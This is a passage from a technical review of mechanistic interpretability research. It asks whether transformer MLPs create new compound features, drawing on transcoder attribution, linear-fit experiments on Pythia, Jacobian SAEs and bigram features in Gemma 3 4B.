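where A(i, j) is the attention weight and M is the head's linear map. The vector Mᵀe works as an encoder direction at position j, so the decomposition can continue from there. Feature k at position j contributes A(i, j) × cₖ × (dₖ · Mᵀe). If a year feature fires at 10, the attention weight is 0.5 and the last product is 0.4 (made-up numbers again), the year contributes 2.

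Dunefsky and colleagues automated the search. Their algorithm starts from one active feature, finds the largest contributions to it, repeats this for each contributor, and keeps only the strongest paths at each step.

Dunefsky and colleagues used de-embeddings to interpret the features. A de-embedding is the list of dot products between a feature's encoder direction and the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which shows how strongly each token would directly activate the feature. For one layer-0 feature, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably fires on Eastern European surnames. De-embeddings are most informative in layer 0, where the MLP's input contains little information besides the current token. For a later feature, they found the layer-0 features with the largest fixed connections to it and de-embedded those.

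### Tracing feature 355 without seeing the text

Researchers who already know when a feature fires may notice only the circuits that fit that knowledge. To avoid this, Dunefsky and colleagues picked features at random from the layer-8 transcoder and tried to work out what each one detects without seeing any text. They could look up the index numbers of the prompts that activated a feature and calculate contributions on those prompts.

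Feature 355's activation exceeded 11 on only 11 of 12,800 prompts. In one of them, its activation at position 37 was 11.91. The table shows the most informative contributions.

| Position | Contributing feature | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (current token) | two layer-0 features | variants of ";" |
| 36 | layer-0 feature | 1973, 1971, 1967, 1966 |
| 35 | layer-6 feature, through layer 0 | "kowski", "chenko", "Burnett", "Hawkins" |
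| 31 | layer-0 feature | "(" |

They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in parenthetical citations. A second prompt also had a semicolon, a year and an opening parenthesis, as well as a feature for words such as "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". When they finally looked at the text, they found that the first prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" and that the other top examples also fitted the guess.

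The layer-0 features also let us reconstruct the tokens around the surname. One feature fires for "P" at position 32, one for "ck" at 34 and one for the year at 36, so position 35 must be the comma after "Poeck". The surname feature in layer 6 therefore fires on the comma. Attention must already have carried the name there, and one of the paths the researchers found runs through a layer-0 head to parts of surnames. A head in layer 7 then moved the result to the semicolon. The model therefore builds the surname feature in several steps, which probably include joining "P", "oe" and "ck".

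The route can also vary between texts. Information about the year reached the semicolon through a layer-5 head in the first prompt and a layer-2 head in the second.

### How a threshold turns a sum into an AND

Before the layer-8 MLP runs, attention adds information about the surname, year and parenthesis to the vector at the semicolon. A transcoder feature takes a weighted sum of this vector's entries and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold set by the offset p. With a high enough threshold, the feature fires only when all the relevant information is present, like the AND neuron in the toy MLP.

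To continue with made-up numbers, suppose the semicolon contributes 4 and the surname, year and parenthesis contribute 2 each. The table shows the feature's activation for three offsets.

| Ingredients present | Sum | Offset −9 | Offset −7 | Offset 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 10 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| All but the parenthesis | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| All but the semicolon | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Only the semicolon | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

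With an offset of −9, the feature is an AND of the four ingredients. With −7, it requires the semicolon and any two of the others. With 0, any one ingredient is enough, so it behaves like an OR. If the transcoder feature reflects something the MLP does, then in the first two cases the MLP would have created a compound concept from parts that attention delivered.

The attribution formula leaves out the offset, so the contributions in a full citation would be 4, 2, 2 and 2 whether the feature computed an AND or an OR. The offset is one of the transcoder's weights and would be easy to compare with the contributions, but Dunefsky and colleagues don't report it. They also don't report how the feature responds to a semicolon in ordinary prose. The examples that activate it most strongly are citations, but this would also be true if ordinary semicolons activated it weakly.

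The real feature is probably more lenient than a strict AND, and seems to weigh evidence about whether the semicolon belongs to a citation. One of its top examples contains "241–247; 1978)", where the semicolon follows page numbers instead of a surname and a year. The comma after the surname makes almost no difference, as the feature fired at 12.5 on "(Leisman, 1976;" and 12.1 on "(Leisman 1976;".

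### Where the combining could happen instead

Some of the combining may happen in attention. The method treats attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head at the semicolon attended to the year. If the head's query detects a semicolon and its key detects a year, the attention score already contains an AND of the two, by the same mechanism as in induction, but the attributions would still show this as a copied year.

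Later work confirms that fixed attention patterns can hide important steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", an attribution graph with fixed patterns shows little beyond the model's attention to "B". By breaking down the attention scores, Kamath and colleagues found heads whose attention depends on features marking the correct answer. Nobody has done this analysis for the heads in the citation case.

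Earlier MLPs may also have done some of the combining. Another strong contribution to feature 355 came from a layer-6 feature at the semicolon. Dunefsky and colleagues interpreted it as a semicolon feature because its largest connections to layer 0 were to the two semicolon features there. But those connections measure only the direct input from the same position. The layer-6 feature could also depend on context that arrives through attention, and so might already be a feature for semicolons in parentheses or in citations. Testing whether a weighted sum of the layer-8 MLP's input recovers "semicolon in a citation" would help to determine whether earlier MLPs contributed.

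The traced features also don't account for everything that drives feature 355. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the feature's activation on the two Leisman texts fell from about 12 to 4.9. This drop probably overstates what the attributions miss, because errors accumulate when each transcoder runs on the output of the previous ones, whereas the attributions use the original model's activations at each layer. Still, the transcoders miss something in those MLPs that affects the feature.

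### The other blind studies

Dunefsky and colleagues carried out nine blind studies in total. They count five as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures.

| What the feature fires on | Their guess | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolons in citations | the same | success |
| The word "All" | the same | success |
| "Told" or "said in an interview" | the same | success |
| "Though" or "although" opening a clause | the same | success |
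| No clear pattern, sometimes Cyrillic text | the same | success |
| Forms of "caught" | past-tense synonyms of "catch" | mostly |
| Not offering or providing something | the same, perhaps in legal text | mostly |
| A local context | phrases like "with a total estimated" | failure |
| Scientific subjects of study | biology as a subject of study | failure |

This is a respectable record for nine randomly chosen features, but the researchers graded their own guesses, and one of the successes was a correct guess that the feature is largely uninterpretable.

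The citation study was also one of the easier ones. Layer-0 features, such as those for "P" and "ck", nearly reveal the prompt's text, so part of the guess came close to reading it. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore barred themselves from seeing which layer-0 features were active in seven of the nine studies. The interview feature is the best example of a compound concept under this stricter rule. They used fixed connections to identify "interview" at the current token and words like "in", "said" and "told" at earlier ones. The top examples matched their guess without notable exceptions.

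The study of "caught" raises a more serious concern. The feature's strongest examples all used "caught" as a participle. In the original model, it fired at 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". After the researchers replaced the earlier MLPs with transcoders, it fired at 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders preserved the response to the word but lost much of its dependence on context, and that dependence is what we most want to explain in a compound concept.

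Dunefsky and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, using all 100 possible starting years in the century. A layer-9 head moves information about the starting year to the last position, where features of the layer-10 transcoder respond to certain ranges of years and make later years more likely. A handful of these features recovered most of the model's performance, while many more of the MLP's neurons were needed to do the same. This is more systematic evidence that an MLP uses information moved by attention, but it doesn't show that the MLP computes an AND, because the starting year alone could determine which features fire.

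In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) have since automated the interpretation of transcoder features from weights. Their method finds the tokens with unusually strong connections to a feature, directly or through earlier features, and keeps those that activate the feature when the model runs. The method produced descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B.

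The method looks for tokens that activate a feature in any context, so most compound features should be among those it couldn't describe. But we can't conclude that three quarters of the features in Llama are compound. Descriptions based on activating text were also poor for the features the method couldn't describe, and some of these may not represent any clear concept.

### Features that resemble logic gates

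Balcells and colleagues looked for combinations across all the SAE features of GPT-2 small at once. They compared every feature with every feature one layer later, about 6 billion pairs in total, and counted a feature as active when it reached at least 20% of its maximum. Two of their measures approximate logical implication:

- Necessity is how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is.
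- Sufficiency is how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is.

If a later feature has a necessity close to 1 with exactly two earlier features, it resembles their AND. Examples are the Estonia feature and a feature that fires on mentions of lamb, whose two earlier features respond to sheep and to the word "Lamb" with a particular suffix. If the sufficiencies are close to 1 instead, the later feature resembles an OR. For example, a feature for the word "Life" fires whenever either of two earlier features does, one for organisations with "Life" in their name and one for terms like "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". The relevant necessities and sufficiencies in these examples are all at least 0.999.

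Balcells and colleagues don't report how many features of either kind they found, so we can't say what share of new features these kinds make up. The labels, which came from GPT-3.5, were also sometimes wrong.

More importantly, each measure tests only half of what a logic gate requires. High necessity shows that both earlier features are active whenever the lamb feature is, but a true AND also requires the lamb feature to be active whenever both earlier features are. The interaction score that Droste and colleagues used on Pythia comes closer to testing for an AND.

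The statistics also don't show how the later feature arises. When Balcells and colleagues switched off earlier features, the effect on later ones was larger for more similar pairs, but the relationship was weak. Redundancy may explain some of this weakness, because a later feature can keep firing if another earlier feature supports it.

The lamb and Estonia examples are less convincing as compound concepts than the citation feature, because their ingredients all seem to describe the same word and could be overlapping features that the earlier SAE learned for it. The ingredients of a citation are separate facts about different tokens. Since the heads that delivered the year and the surname are in layers 2 to 7, SAE features for these facts could already be active at the semicolon before layer 8. A useful check would be whether the necessity measure links those features to an SAE feature for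 citation semicolons.

The OR examples are the weakest evidence of computation in the MLP. If two earlier features are never active together, their OR is their sum, so a weighted sum of their activations recovers it exactly. The later SAE may just have merged two features that the earlier one had split.

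## How much of the MLP's feature-to-feature map is linear in Pythia models

The linear part of an MLP's computation only re-expresses information already in its input, even if an SAE represents the result as a new feature. When researchers vary one input feature of a Pythia MLP at a time, the output features nearly always respond linearly. This suggests that much apparent novelty is relabelling, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because an AND of two features can respond linearly to each while the other is held fixed. Replacing a whole Pythia MLP with a linear map does little harm to the model in some layers and severe harm in others.

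To separate the linear part from the rest, write the MLP as

MLP(x) = Lx + b + n(x)

where L and b give the best linear fit over typical text and n(x) is the remainder. As with attention under a fixed pattern, the linear part makes nothing newly readable. And because the fit is the best one available, no weighted sum of x predicts any part of n(x) better than a constant does. Anything the MLP makes newly readable must therefore come from n(x).

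The remainder can be a small share of the MLP's output and still contain many new features. A feature that fires at strength 1 on one token in a thousand has a variance of only about 0.001, so an MLP could write many such features while Lx + b still accounted for most of the variance in its output.

### A transcoder with a linear path

A plain transcoder can imitate an MLP only with sparse features, so it has to use some of them for the linear part. A skip transcoder adds a linear path for this purpose:

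MLP(x) ≈ D · TopK(Ex + p) + Sx + q

The matrix S connects the input directly to the output. D and S start at zero, and q starts at the MLP's average output, so training begins from a constant prediction.

The sparsity limit doesn't apply to a skip transcoder's linear path. Suppose a feature a lies along u in the MLP's input and the MLP copies it to a new direction w. A plain transcoder needs a unit that detects u and writes w, which takes up one of the few active slots on every token where a is present. A skip transcoder can do the copying in S, as the matrix wuᵀ, and use the slot for something else. The remaining features should tend to be ones that a linear map can't reproduce, which makes them good candidates for newly readable information.

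This sorting would be imperfect in both directions. If a and b are common and the transcoder has no unit for their AND, S can absorb up to two thirds of the AND's variance, so the linear path then contains an approximation of a new feature. Some copied features may also stay among the sparse ones, because reading along u picks up noise from the many other features that share the input space. A unit with a threshold removes most of that noise, while S passes it on.

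Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, trained a skip transcoder on the sixth-layer MLP of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. The transcoder had 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. They report that adding the linear path made it approximate the MLP more closely without lowering its automated interpretability scores. The approximation was still rough, since replacing this one MLP with the transcoder raised the model's loss to about that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on a quarter of the data. The part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce could also contain new features.

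In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained skip transcoders on two SmolLM2 models, with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. They based this choice on earlier comparisons, in which transcoders had higher average interpretability scores than SAEs but sometimes worse reconstruction. Adding a linear path removed this disadvantage.

The largest release so far is Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which includes transcoders trained on every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At a given number of active features, transcoders with a linear path left less of the MLP's output unexplained. On an example prompt, their attribution graphs also needed fewer features to account for the same share of influence on the model's prediction.

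These gains don't show what the linear path does. The paper that introduced skip transcoders left the analysis of S to future work, as did Paulo and Belrose. McDougall and colleagues write that the features focus on "genuinely new or nonlinear structure" while the linear path handles direct carry-through. They give this as a reason for the design, but their evaluations don't test it.

Their release includes matching transcoders with and without the linear path, which would make the claim fairly easy to test. If the claim is right, features that merely copy should appear in the transcoders without the linear path and be missing from those with it. Some features would differ anyway, since two training runs rarely find the same ones. The release also includes a few transcoders that differ only in their random seed, and comparing these could show how much of the difference to discount.

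Anthropic proposes a related method, sparse mixtures of linear transforms, in an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread. It replaces the single linear path with many linear maps, only a few of which are active on each token. The researchers aptly describe these maps as an MLP counterpart to attention heads. Once we know which maps are active, the output is a linear function of the input, so anything newly readable has to come from the choice of maps.

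### Replacing a whole MLP with a linear map

The best linear fit L doesn't require a transcoder. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, showed how to calculate it from the MLP's weights if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Write the MLP as W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ is the activation function. Their formulas then reduce to

L = W₂ G W₁

where G is a diagonal matrix containing each neuron's average slope. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, so its average slope is the share of inputs on which it fires. A neuron that fires on 1% of inputs enters L at a hundredth of its full weight. The linear fit therefore almost ignores rare detectors, which are the neurons most likely to compute something specific.

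Belrose and Rigg tested their method only on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The linear fit got much worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, while a quadratic fit hardly changed and still explained over 95% of the variance at the end. A network with a good quadratic fit can still compute a lot, because quadratic functions include products such as ab, which is the AND of a and b.

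The most direct evidence for language models comes from *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026). Balogh recorded each MLP's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, used regression to fit a linear map from inputs to outputs, and ran the model with that map in place of the MLP. The table shows how much this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for the least and most affected layers tested.

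| Model | Layers tested | Least affected layer | Most affected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5: +8.6% | layer 2: +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12: +3.1% | layer 6: +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6: +7.4% | layer 2: +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | layer 10: +1.9% | layer 0: +513.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | layer 5: +0.4% | layer 31: +3.7% |

Balogh concludes that most MLP computation is close to linear. This seems right for GPT-2 Large and for the middle of Pythia-2.8B, where replacing the MLP in any one of layers 7 to 15 with a linear map raises perplexity by less than 4%. It is much less convincing for the smaller Pythia models. The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how much deleting the MLP would raise perplexity. If deletion raised it by 5%, a linear map that raised it by 3% would have preserved less than half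 of the MLP's contribution.

There is also an error in the other direction. In Pythia-2.8B, the regression uses 10,000 tokens, only about four for each of the input's 2,560 dimensions. With so little data, it fits some noise, so a better linear map might do less damage.

The extreme result for layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B is plausibly due to the first MLP receiving only the current token. This MLP can act as a lookup table with one entry per token, and a linear map has far too few free parameters to reproduce an arbitrary table of about 50,000 entries. If the MLP does act this way, it makes many facts about single tokens newly readable. But this doesn't explain why the same replacement did less damage (9.5% to 27.1%) in the three smaller Pythia models.

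Balogh suggests that Pythia's MLPs may be less linear than GPT-2's partly because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel and uses different position encodings. We should therefore be careful about generalising between Pythia and other models.

Replacing the MLP with a linear map raises the loss mainly on a few tokens, at least in GPT-2. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map added 0.003 to the loss on the median token, but 0.45 or more on the worst 5%. We'd expect this pattern if the MLP's nonlinear work consisted mostly of computing rare features, but tokens with unusually large activations could also produce it.

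Balogh also found that the token itself hardly predicts where the nonlinearity matters. A list of 221 tokens that seemed to need it in one set of Wikipedia articles was useless on another, and how much each token needed it had a correlation of 0.04 between the two sets. Balogh infers that the need depends on context, which would fit compound concepts like the semicolon in a citation, but the evidence for this is thin. A classifier given only what context had added to the vector reached an AUROC of at most 0.605 in the three layers tested, and one that used the type of token reached 0.607.

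### Learning sparse connections between features

A linear map between whole vectors doesn't tell us which features feed which. An earlier, informal experiment on Pythia-70M tried to learn this directly. The researchers trained one SAE on the residual stream before an MLP and another on the MLP's output, then looked for a matrix W such that

output features ≈ W · input features

with a penalty on the size of W's entries to keep most of them near zero. If this worked, each output feature would be a short weighted sum of input features.

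A small MLP trained on the same task did better than the linear map on average, but most features showed almost no difference. The linear map's error exceeded the small MLP's by less than 0.001 for 78%, 96%, 97%, 98% and 99.1% of output features in layers 1 to 5, respectively.

Two of the connections they found show how a linear map can produce a feature that looks new:

- One output feature is 0.26 times a feature for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old", plus 0.10 times one for "young".
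- Another is 0.68 times a feature for words like "said", minus 0.21 times a feature for such words shortly after a quotation.

The first feature resembles an OR. The second fires on "said" when no quotation precedes it. Its second input feature, b, fires only where its first, a, does, so "a and not b" is exactly a − b. A linear readout could therefore recover this concept before the MLP ran, even though it sounds compound, so how a concept sounds is a poor guide to whether it required nonlinear computation.

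The high percentages are less informative than these examples. If a feature fires at strength 1 on one token in a thousand, predicting zero on every token gives an average squared error of 0.001. A linear map could therefore fail completely on a rare AND and still meet the error threshold. The researchers also divided the errors by the size of each layer's activations, which makes the threshold even more lenient in layers with large activations. They acknowledge that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

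A similar comparison for attention also suggests that the method is too lenient. The researchers tried to predict attention's output features from the input features at the same position, which seemed to work for many of them. They found this strange, since attention mainly brings in information from other positions. The current position may already contain some of that information from earlier layers, but rare features could produce the same result because they are usually zero and so easy to predict.

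The features that a linear map predicted worst were mostly unusual ones that fire very strongly on the first few tokens of a text and on its first full stop or line break. Squared error gives the most weight to features with large activations, so an experiment like this one would reveal them much more readily than it would reveal a rare compound concept.

### The slopes between input and output features

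In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the two SAEs together, rather than fitting connections between finished SAEs, so that each output feature would depend on few input features. They measured this dependence in the MLP itself.

Let c be the list of feature activations from the SAE on the MLP's input. To find out what the MLP does with these features, decode c into a vector, run the MLP on it, and encode the result with the output SAE:

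g(c) = TopK(E′ · MLP(D · TopK(c) + q) + p′)

Here D and q belong to the input SAE, and E′ and p′ to the output SAE. The function g is the MLP rewritten as a map from features to features. Its Jacobian is the table of slopes

J(i, j) = ∂gᵢ / ∂cⱼ

which says how much output feature i changes when input feature j changes slightly. If both features are active, the chain rule gives

J(i, j) = Σₙ (eᵢ · wₙ) × φ′(hₙ) × (vₙ · dⱼ)

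where the sum runs over the MLP's neurons. From right to left, vₙ · dⱼ is how strongly feature j's decoder direction drives neuron n, φ′(hₙ) is the slope of the neuron's activation function at its current input, and eᵢ · wₙ is how strongly the neuron's output drives feature i. Only the middle factor depends on the text, so a connection can change between tokens only if neurons move to a different part of their activation function.

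The training loss adds the slopes to the two reconstruction errors:

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖m − m̂‖² + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |J(i, j)|

where m is the MLP's output, k is the number of active features in each SAE, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Computing the last term directly would be impractical, because with about 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, there would be about a trillion slopes. TopK makes nearly all of them exactly zero. A tiny change to an input feature outside the top k leaves it outside, so the first TopK in g removes the change, and an output feature outside the top k stays at zero after a tiny change. That leaves only k × k slopes per token (1,024 for k = 32) instead of about a billion, and three matrix multiplications are enough to compute them. Training the pair on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty added little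 to the time needed to train two.

The main results come from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, with 64 features per residual stream dimension. Farnik and colleagues counted how many of the k × k slopes exceeded small thresholds such as 0.01, averaged over 10 million tokens, and found far fewer than with ordinary SAEs. At λ = 0.5 the reconstructions were only slightly worse, and automated interpretability scores were about the same. Stronger penalties damaged the reconstructions, almost entirely on the output side.

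A penalty on slopes could shrink them all without making the connections sparser. One test for this compared measures of the Jacobian's size that give different weight to its largest entries. The measures that depend mostly on the largest slopes stayed about the same, while those that count all slopes more evenly fell, so the penalty mostly did make the connections sparser.

They also repeated the training on a version of the model with random weights. Slopes were sparser in the trained model than in the random one, even with ordinary SAEs, and the penalty made a bigger difference in the trained model. This control is valuable because ordinary SAEs get roughly equal interpretability scores on trained and random transformers. The difference in sparsity suggests that the sparse connections reflect something the model learned.

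### How linear the individual connections are

A slope describes only the effect of small changes, and a feature with a near-zero slope might still have a large effect when it changes more. Farnik and colleagues therefore tested larger changes too. They took an active input feature and an active output feature, held all other input features at their current values, and varied the input feature from 0 to at least 5 (its typical value was 2.5). Of 10,000 curves of output against input, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to a threshold and straight after it, and 2% had some other shape.

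They also subtracted 1 from the input feature and compared the change in the output feature with the slope. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the slope predicted the size of the change almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. In a smaller sample from Pythia-70M, most failures occurred when the input feature was just above a threshold, so subtracting 1 switched the output feature off.

If we take these results at face value, the MLP mostly multiplies a feature by a number and writes it in a different direction. An output feature could then count as newborn by the method Laptev and colleagues used on Gemma, because its decoder direction is unlike any in the MLP's input, even though the information it carries was already readable there.

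The strongest connections support this interpretation. In one of the 32 pairs with the largest average slopes, both features fire just before the "'t" in words like "didn't" and "isn't". In the top example, the slope peaks at 0.40, the input feature's activation at 19.4 and the output feature's at 6.2. If these peaks fall on the same token, the input feature contributes about 7.7, more than enough to explain the output feature's activation. The MLP seems to be moving an existing feature to another direction.

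Not all strong connections work this way. In the first example for another of the 32 pairs, the slope reaches 0.33 but the input feature's activation reaches only 0.57. The input therefore contributes at most about 0.2 to an output activation that reaches 4.7, and most of the output must come from elsewhere. Farnik and colleagues found such pairs generally interpretable but call the interpretations subtle and complex. In a small sample from Pythia-70M, the slope was nearly uncorrelated with how strongly either feature fired.

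The 88% and 97.7% are less informative about the connections that matter, because they are shares of all active pairs and the training had pushed most slopes towards zero. Pairs with a nearly flat relationship also count as linear. For the median pair in layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the average size of the slope was about 0.0007, so removing an input feature of typical strength would change the output feature by less than 0.002. The share of linear pairs among those with large slopes would be more informative.

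### An AND that passes the test

The more serious problem is that the test varies one feature at a time. Take the toy neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) and suppose that a and b are both present at strength 1. With b held at 1, the output is

ReLU(a + 1 − 1) = a

for every a from 0 upwards. This is a perfectly straight line with slope 1, and subtracting 1 from a lowers the output by exactly 1. The same is true for b. Both pairs pass both tests, although the neuron computes an AND.

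The AND is nonlinear because the slope for one feature depends on the other feature. With b held at 0, the slope of a is zero until a reaches 1. When only one of the features is present at strength 1, the output feature is off. The test excludes such cases because it includes only pairs in which both the input and the output feature are active, so it covers the AND only where it behaves like a sum. In principle, every pair in the sample could be linear even if every output feature were an AND.

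With a higher threshold, the response curve would still show some sign of the AND. If a and b are both at 2.5 and the neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 4), its response to a is flat up to 1.5 and linear after that. The 10% of curves with a threshold may include cases like this, but we can't tell how many because the output SAE also creates thresholds. It sets an output feature to zero when the feature drops out of the top 32, even if the MLP's response is smooth.

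If an MLP were linear, the slope for a given pair would be the same on every token. In the paper's statistics, the standard deviation of the median pair's slope across tokens is about a quarter of the slope's average size in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and nearly 40% in Pythia-410M. So the connections are fairly stable, but context changes them. These estimates are rough, since the median pair occurred only two to six times, and they still leave out tokens on which the output feature is off.

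A better test would remove two input features, first separately and then together, and compute

g(both) − g(only a) − g(only b) + g(neither)

for each output feature. The result is 0 for any linear function and 1 for the toy AND. Droste and colleagues used an expression of the same form to rank their triples in another Pythia model, but with averages over text instead of interventions. With only 32 active input features per token, there are 496 pairs to try, so the experiment would be affordable.

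Balogh's replacements avoid the problem of varying one feature at a time, because all features vary together in ordinary text. The replacements degrade Pythia-410M by between 3.1% and 28.6%, depending on the layer, which shows that its MLPs are not linear as wholes, even if their individual connections look linear. That leaves room for a good deal of new computation, particularly in layer 6. Balogh did not test layer 15 in this model, so we can't compare the two measures on the same MLP.

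### Cutting the weak connections

A connection with a small slope might still matter to the model's predictions. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested this by cutting connections between features, starting with the least important, and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. A pair of SAEs scores well if most connections can be cut without changing the predictions much. The researchers used a four-layer toy model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare.

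Overall, Jacobian SAEs scored only 8.54% better than ordinary TopK SAEs. They scored 24.5% and 9.6% better in the two middle layers and 14% worse in the last. In the first layer they were about seven times as bad, but both scores were tiny, and Fillingham and colleagues suspect poor tuning. The scores also depend on how well the SAEs reconstruct the activations, so they don't measure the sparsity of the connections alone. Still, much sparser slopes seem to simplify what the model needs only modestly, at least in a very small model.

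The experiments also show why Jacobian SAEs are hard to extend beyond a single MLP. The normalization before each sublayer makes every entry of the residual stream depend on all the others, so the efficient formula for the derivatives no longer works. Fillingham and colleagues had to replace the normalization with a function that acts on each entry separately, then retrain the model with it. They could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across a whole transformer layer, which includes attention.

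They therefore propose an alternative, the Staircase SAE, in which the SAE at each layer contains all the features of the SAEs before it, plus a new batch. This addresses one of the main difficulties in searching for new features, because a feature that persists from one layer to the next can keep the same unit instead of getting a slightly different one from a separate training run. At each layer, 25% to 45% of the active features came from the new batch.

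These shares are lower than the one Balcells and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, but they are based on active features rather than on counting each feature once. They may also be too low, because later layers can adjust the shared units during training, and a unit from an early batch could end up being used mainly for a later layer. A Staircase SAE, like any SAE, can also place a merged pair of old features in its new batch.

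### Gated MLPs

Farnik and colleagues studied only the older type of MLP that Pythia and GPT-2 use. Gemma and Llama use gated MLPs, which compute two linear functions of the input, apply φ to one, and multiply the results entry by entry:

φ(W₁x + b₁) ⊙ (Vx + b₂)

A final matrix then maps the products to the output. Farnik and colleagues expect their method to extend easily to this design, but the pairwise test would be even less informative there. Suppose a gated unit computes ab, the AND of a and b, with φ as the identity for simplicity. For any fixed b, ab is linear in a over any range.

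A bilinear MLP, which is a gated MLP without the activation function φ, is not linear, because it multiplies features, and a product of two features is enough to make their AND newly readable. Balogh seems to overlook this when citing the good performance of models with bilinear MLPs as a reason to expect that a linear map captures most of what an MLP does.

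## Bigram features in Gemma 3 4B and whether the MLP computes them

Many transcoder features fire on a particular two-word phrase, or bigram, such as "social security". Because a transcoder only approximates an MLP, it could have a feature for the phrase even if the MLP handled the two words separately. The feature alone therefore doesn't show that the MLP computes an AND of the two words once attention has brought the first to the position of the second. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes the general problem that a replacement can produce the right outputs by a different mechanism, just as different algorithms can sort the same list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure, in which transcoders that write to several layers can turn a circuit of several steps into a sum of one-step circuits.

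Most of the evidence on bigrams comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which mainly studies Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model. Shabalin and Piotrowski found phrase features in the model's early layers that no single neuron matches. They also found that the transcoder features with the clearest counterpart in the MLP are those that track a single neuron, and that these are scarce in early layers. It is therefore still unclear whether the MLP creates the bigram features.

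### The test on 1,500 phrases

Shabalin and Piotrowski collected two-word phrases from a billion tokens of web text. They kept those that occurred at least 3,000 times and chose the 1,500 whose words occur together most often relative to how common each word is. Following Gurnee and colleagues, they gathered 1,600 examples of each phrase, plus 800 examples in which the second word follows a different word and 800 in which a different word follows the first. These additional examples help distinguish a unit that detects "social security" from one that detects only "security".

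For each phrase, they searched layers 0 to 5 for the unit that best separated the phrase from the other examples. They then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit.

| Units | AUROC with one unit | AUROC with eight units | Phrase in the top example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Google's transcoders | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
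| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoders | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |

The last column is the most informative because a neuron can separate a phrase from its near misses and still fire more strongly on something unrelated. The Pythia neuron for "prime factors", for example, fired more strongly on fragments of German words. The high AUROC values for neurons therefore don't show that any neuron is specific to a phrase.

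Transcoders have an advantage partly because they have more features than the MLP has neurons. Google's have about 262,000 features per layer, while Gemma 3 4B's MLP has 10,240 neurons. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, splits most of each MLP into 128 small networks and runs eight of them on each token. Together, these networks have about 90,000 neurons per layer, and for 20.1% of the phrases, the chosen neuron's top example contained the phrase. Evidently, an MLP with enough neurons can have separate neurons for detecting some phrases.

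The Qwen results are a reason for caution because whether a phrase gets its own feature depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. The transcoders that reached 21.7% used a Matryoshka objective, which trains the first part of the feature list to work without the rest. Ordinary TopK transcoders trained on the same MLP had a similar AUROC but reached only 2.6%.

### How a transcoder could invent a phrase feature

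Suppose attention has brought "social" to the position of "security". Let a be 1 if "social" is present and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for "security". If the MLP just copies each word to a new direction, its output is a·s + b·t, where s and t are orthogonal. This map is linear, so anything that can be read linearly from its output could already be read linearly from its input.

A transcoder can reproduce this output with one feature for each word. But as with the look-alike in the SAE example, sparsity favours adding a third feature for the pair, which fires at ReLU(a + b − 1) and writes s + t. This third feature predicts the MLP's output perfectly, and its top example contains the phrase, even though the transcoder computes an AND and the MLP does not.

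If the MLP computes the AND, its output contains a part that appears only when both words do. Applying the test suggested earlier for pairs of features in Pythia to the MLP's average output with both words, only the first, only the second, and neither would isolate this part. Shabalin and Piotrowski's examples already cover the first three cases, so the test would need little new data. They instead compared transcoder features with the MLP's neurons and slopes, and with features from other training runs.

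### Features that track single neurons

Gemma's MLPs are gated, so the activation of a neuron with gate weights g and up weights u is

φ(g · x)(u · x)

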